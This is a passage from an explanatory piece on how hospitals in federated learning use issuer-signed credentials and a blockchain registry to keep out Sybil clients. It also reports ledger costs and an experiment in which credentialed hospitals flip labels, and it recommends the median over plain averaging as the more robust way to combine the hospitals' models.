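1. A hospital creates a pair of cryptographic keys and shows its licence and accreditation to an issuer, such as a licensing board or health ministry.
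2. If the documents are in order, the issuer signs a credential that contains the hospital's ledger address, the issue time and an expiry date.
3. A registry, which is a program on a blockchain, checks the signature and dates and authorises the address.
4. In each round, the hospital trains the shared model and sends the registry a commitment, a short code computed from its finished model. The model itself goes directly to the server.
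5. The server averages only models that match a commitment accepted from the same sender in that round.

The commitment is a code that prevents anyone from substituting a different model later. The registry stores only this code, so the ledger cost doesn't depend on the model's size. If the issuer revokes a hospital's credential, the registry rejects every credential the issuer had given that hospital's address before the revocation, so an excluded hospital can't return by presenting an old one.

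In the training experiments, Tertulino and colleagues used a simpler version in which the issuer checks the documents and authorises addresses directly. They tested the signed credentials separately, and the registry rejected forged, expired, revoked and borrowed ones.

Their proof that no unauthorised client can affect the model rests on four assumptions:

- The issuer is honest, and nobody has stolen its signing key.
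- The signatures and the codes computed from the models are secure.
- The ledger preserves its records and eventually includes every valid transaction.
- The server averages exactly the models that the registry admitted.

The registry identifies hospitals only by address, so an excluded hospital stays out only if the issuer notices when it reapplies with a new address. A careless or corrupt issuer could also approve hospitals that don't exist, which would make Sybil attacks possible again. The public record would show which credentials the issuer had approved, but only after the fake hospitals had joined.

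The ledger fee for a new identity is trivial. At the prices Tertulino and colleagues assume, authorising a signed credential costs about $5 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. An attacker's main difficulty is deceiving or corrupting the issuer. Failed attempts incur no fee, so fees don't discourage an attacker from flooding the system with requests.

Honest hospitals pay more because they send a commitment every round. With ten hospitals, the estimated cost is $28 per round on Ethereum, or about $2,800 for 100 rounds. It falls to $0.14 per round on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions separately and posts compressed records to Ethereum. On a local test ledger, a commitment took about 50 milliseconds, or 1% of a hospital's training time. Median confirmation time was 1.2 seconds on Arbitrum's public test network and 10.6 seconds on Ethereum's, the latter about twice as long as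 a round of local training.

A consortium could exclude Sybils without a blockchain by having the same issuer sign ordinary digital certificates, which the server could check with negligible computation. The ledger is useful mainly when the hospitals don't want to rely on the server's operator to apply the admission rules, because any member can inspect the record of authorisations and commitments. Members still can't use it to verify that the server averaged the admitted models correctly.

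### Hospitals that attack with a valid credential

The gate kept out every Sybil in the experiments described earlier, but it doesn't check what admitted clients submit. Tertulino and colleagues tested this weakness with ten credentialed hospitals and no Sybils. From round 10, one or two of the hospitals trained on their own records with the death and survival labels swapped. For this role, the researchers chose the hospitals with the most data, which have the greatest influence on a plain average. The table gives the mean AUC over three runs, with the lowest and highest results for plain averaging in brackets.

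| Hospitals flipping labels | Gate, then plain averaging | Gate, then median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.893 |
| One | 0.746 (0.480–0.886) | 0.894 |
| Two | 0.411 (0.204–0.810) | 0.893 |

One attacking hospital did little harm in two of the three runs but pushed the AUC below 0.5 in the third. Two attacking hospitals pushed it below 0.5 in two of the three runs. The median withstood both attacks because the attackers were a small minority of the admitted hospitals. The gate makes such a small minority much more likely, since an attacker can't pass one compromised hospital off as ten.

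Tertulino and colleagues recommend applying the gate and then a robust rule such as the median. The attackers in their study reported their dataset sizes truthfully and didn't coordinate or try to cause a specific error. A hospital that exaggerated the size of its dataset could do more damage under plain averaging. A hospital that kept its model close to the consensus could still bias the median.

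### What honest newcomers have to do

Probation delays honest newcomers, and for phones the delay can be very long. In the earlier example of 30,000 phones, each phone takes part in about one round in a hundred, so a probation period of ten submissions would last about 1,000 rounds. Many honest phones would leave before it ended, while an attacker could keep its Sybils online and finish sooner.

Proof of work requires newcomers to use computing time and energy. SyDeLP requires the most work from newcomers, because they start at full difficulty while established participants get easier puzzles. The puzzle must be easy enough for the slowest honest device to finish before the deadline. By Douceur's argument about unequal resources, an attacker with a processor five times as fast as that device can therefore support five identities.

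Unusual clients may never earn the discount. For example, if the hospital with rare lung-disease patients joined a network that used SyDeLP and the filter rejected its model every time, the hospital would solve a full-difficulty puzzle in each round and contribute nothing.

With a credential, the hospital submits documents once, and its model can count fully from the first round. This is reasonable for a licensed institution, but most phone users have no equivalent licence, and an authority that checked their identities would reduce their anonymity. Friedman and Resnick's once-only identifiers are meant to avoid this loss of anonymity, because the authority can issue them without learning which identifier each person uses.

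Strong identities can also make wrongful exclusion permanent, because if the server mistakes the rare-disease hospital for an attacker, the hospital can't get a second credential. Even if the server never excludes the hospital, the aggregation rule used after the gate determines whether its data count. Plain averaging would include its adjustment for the rare disease, but the median would discard it. Tertulino and colleagues consider plain averaging appropriate only if every credentialed hospital is trustworthy. They didn't test the gate with centred clipping, which could limit a malicious hospital's influence while still letting the model learn from the rare-disease hospital's patients.
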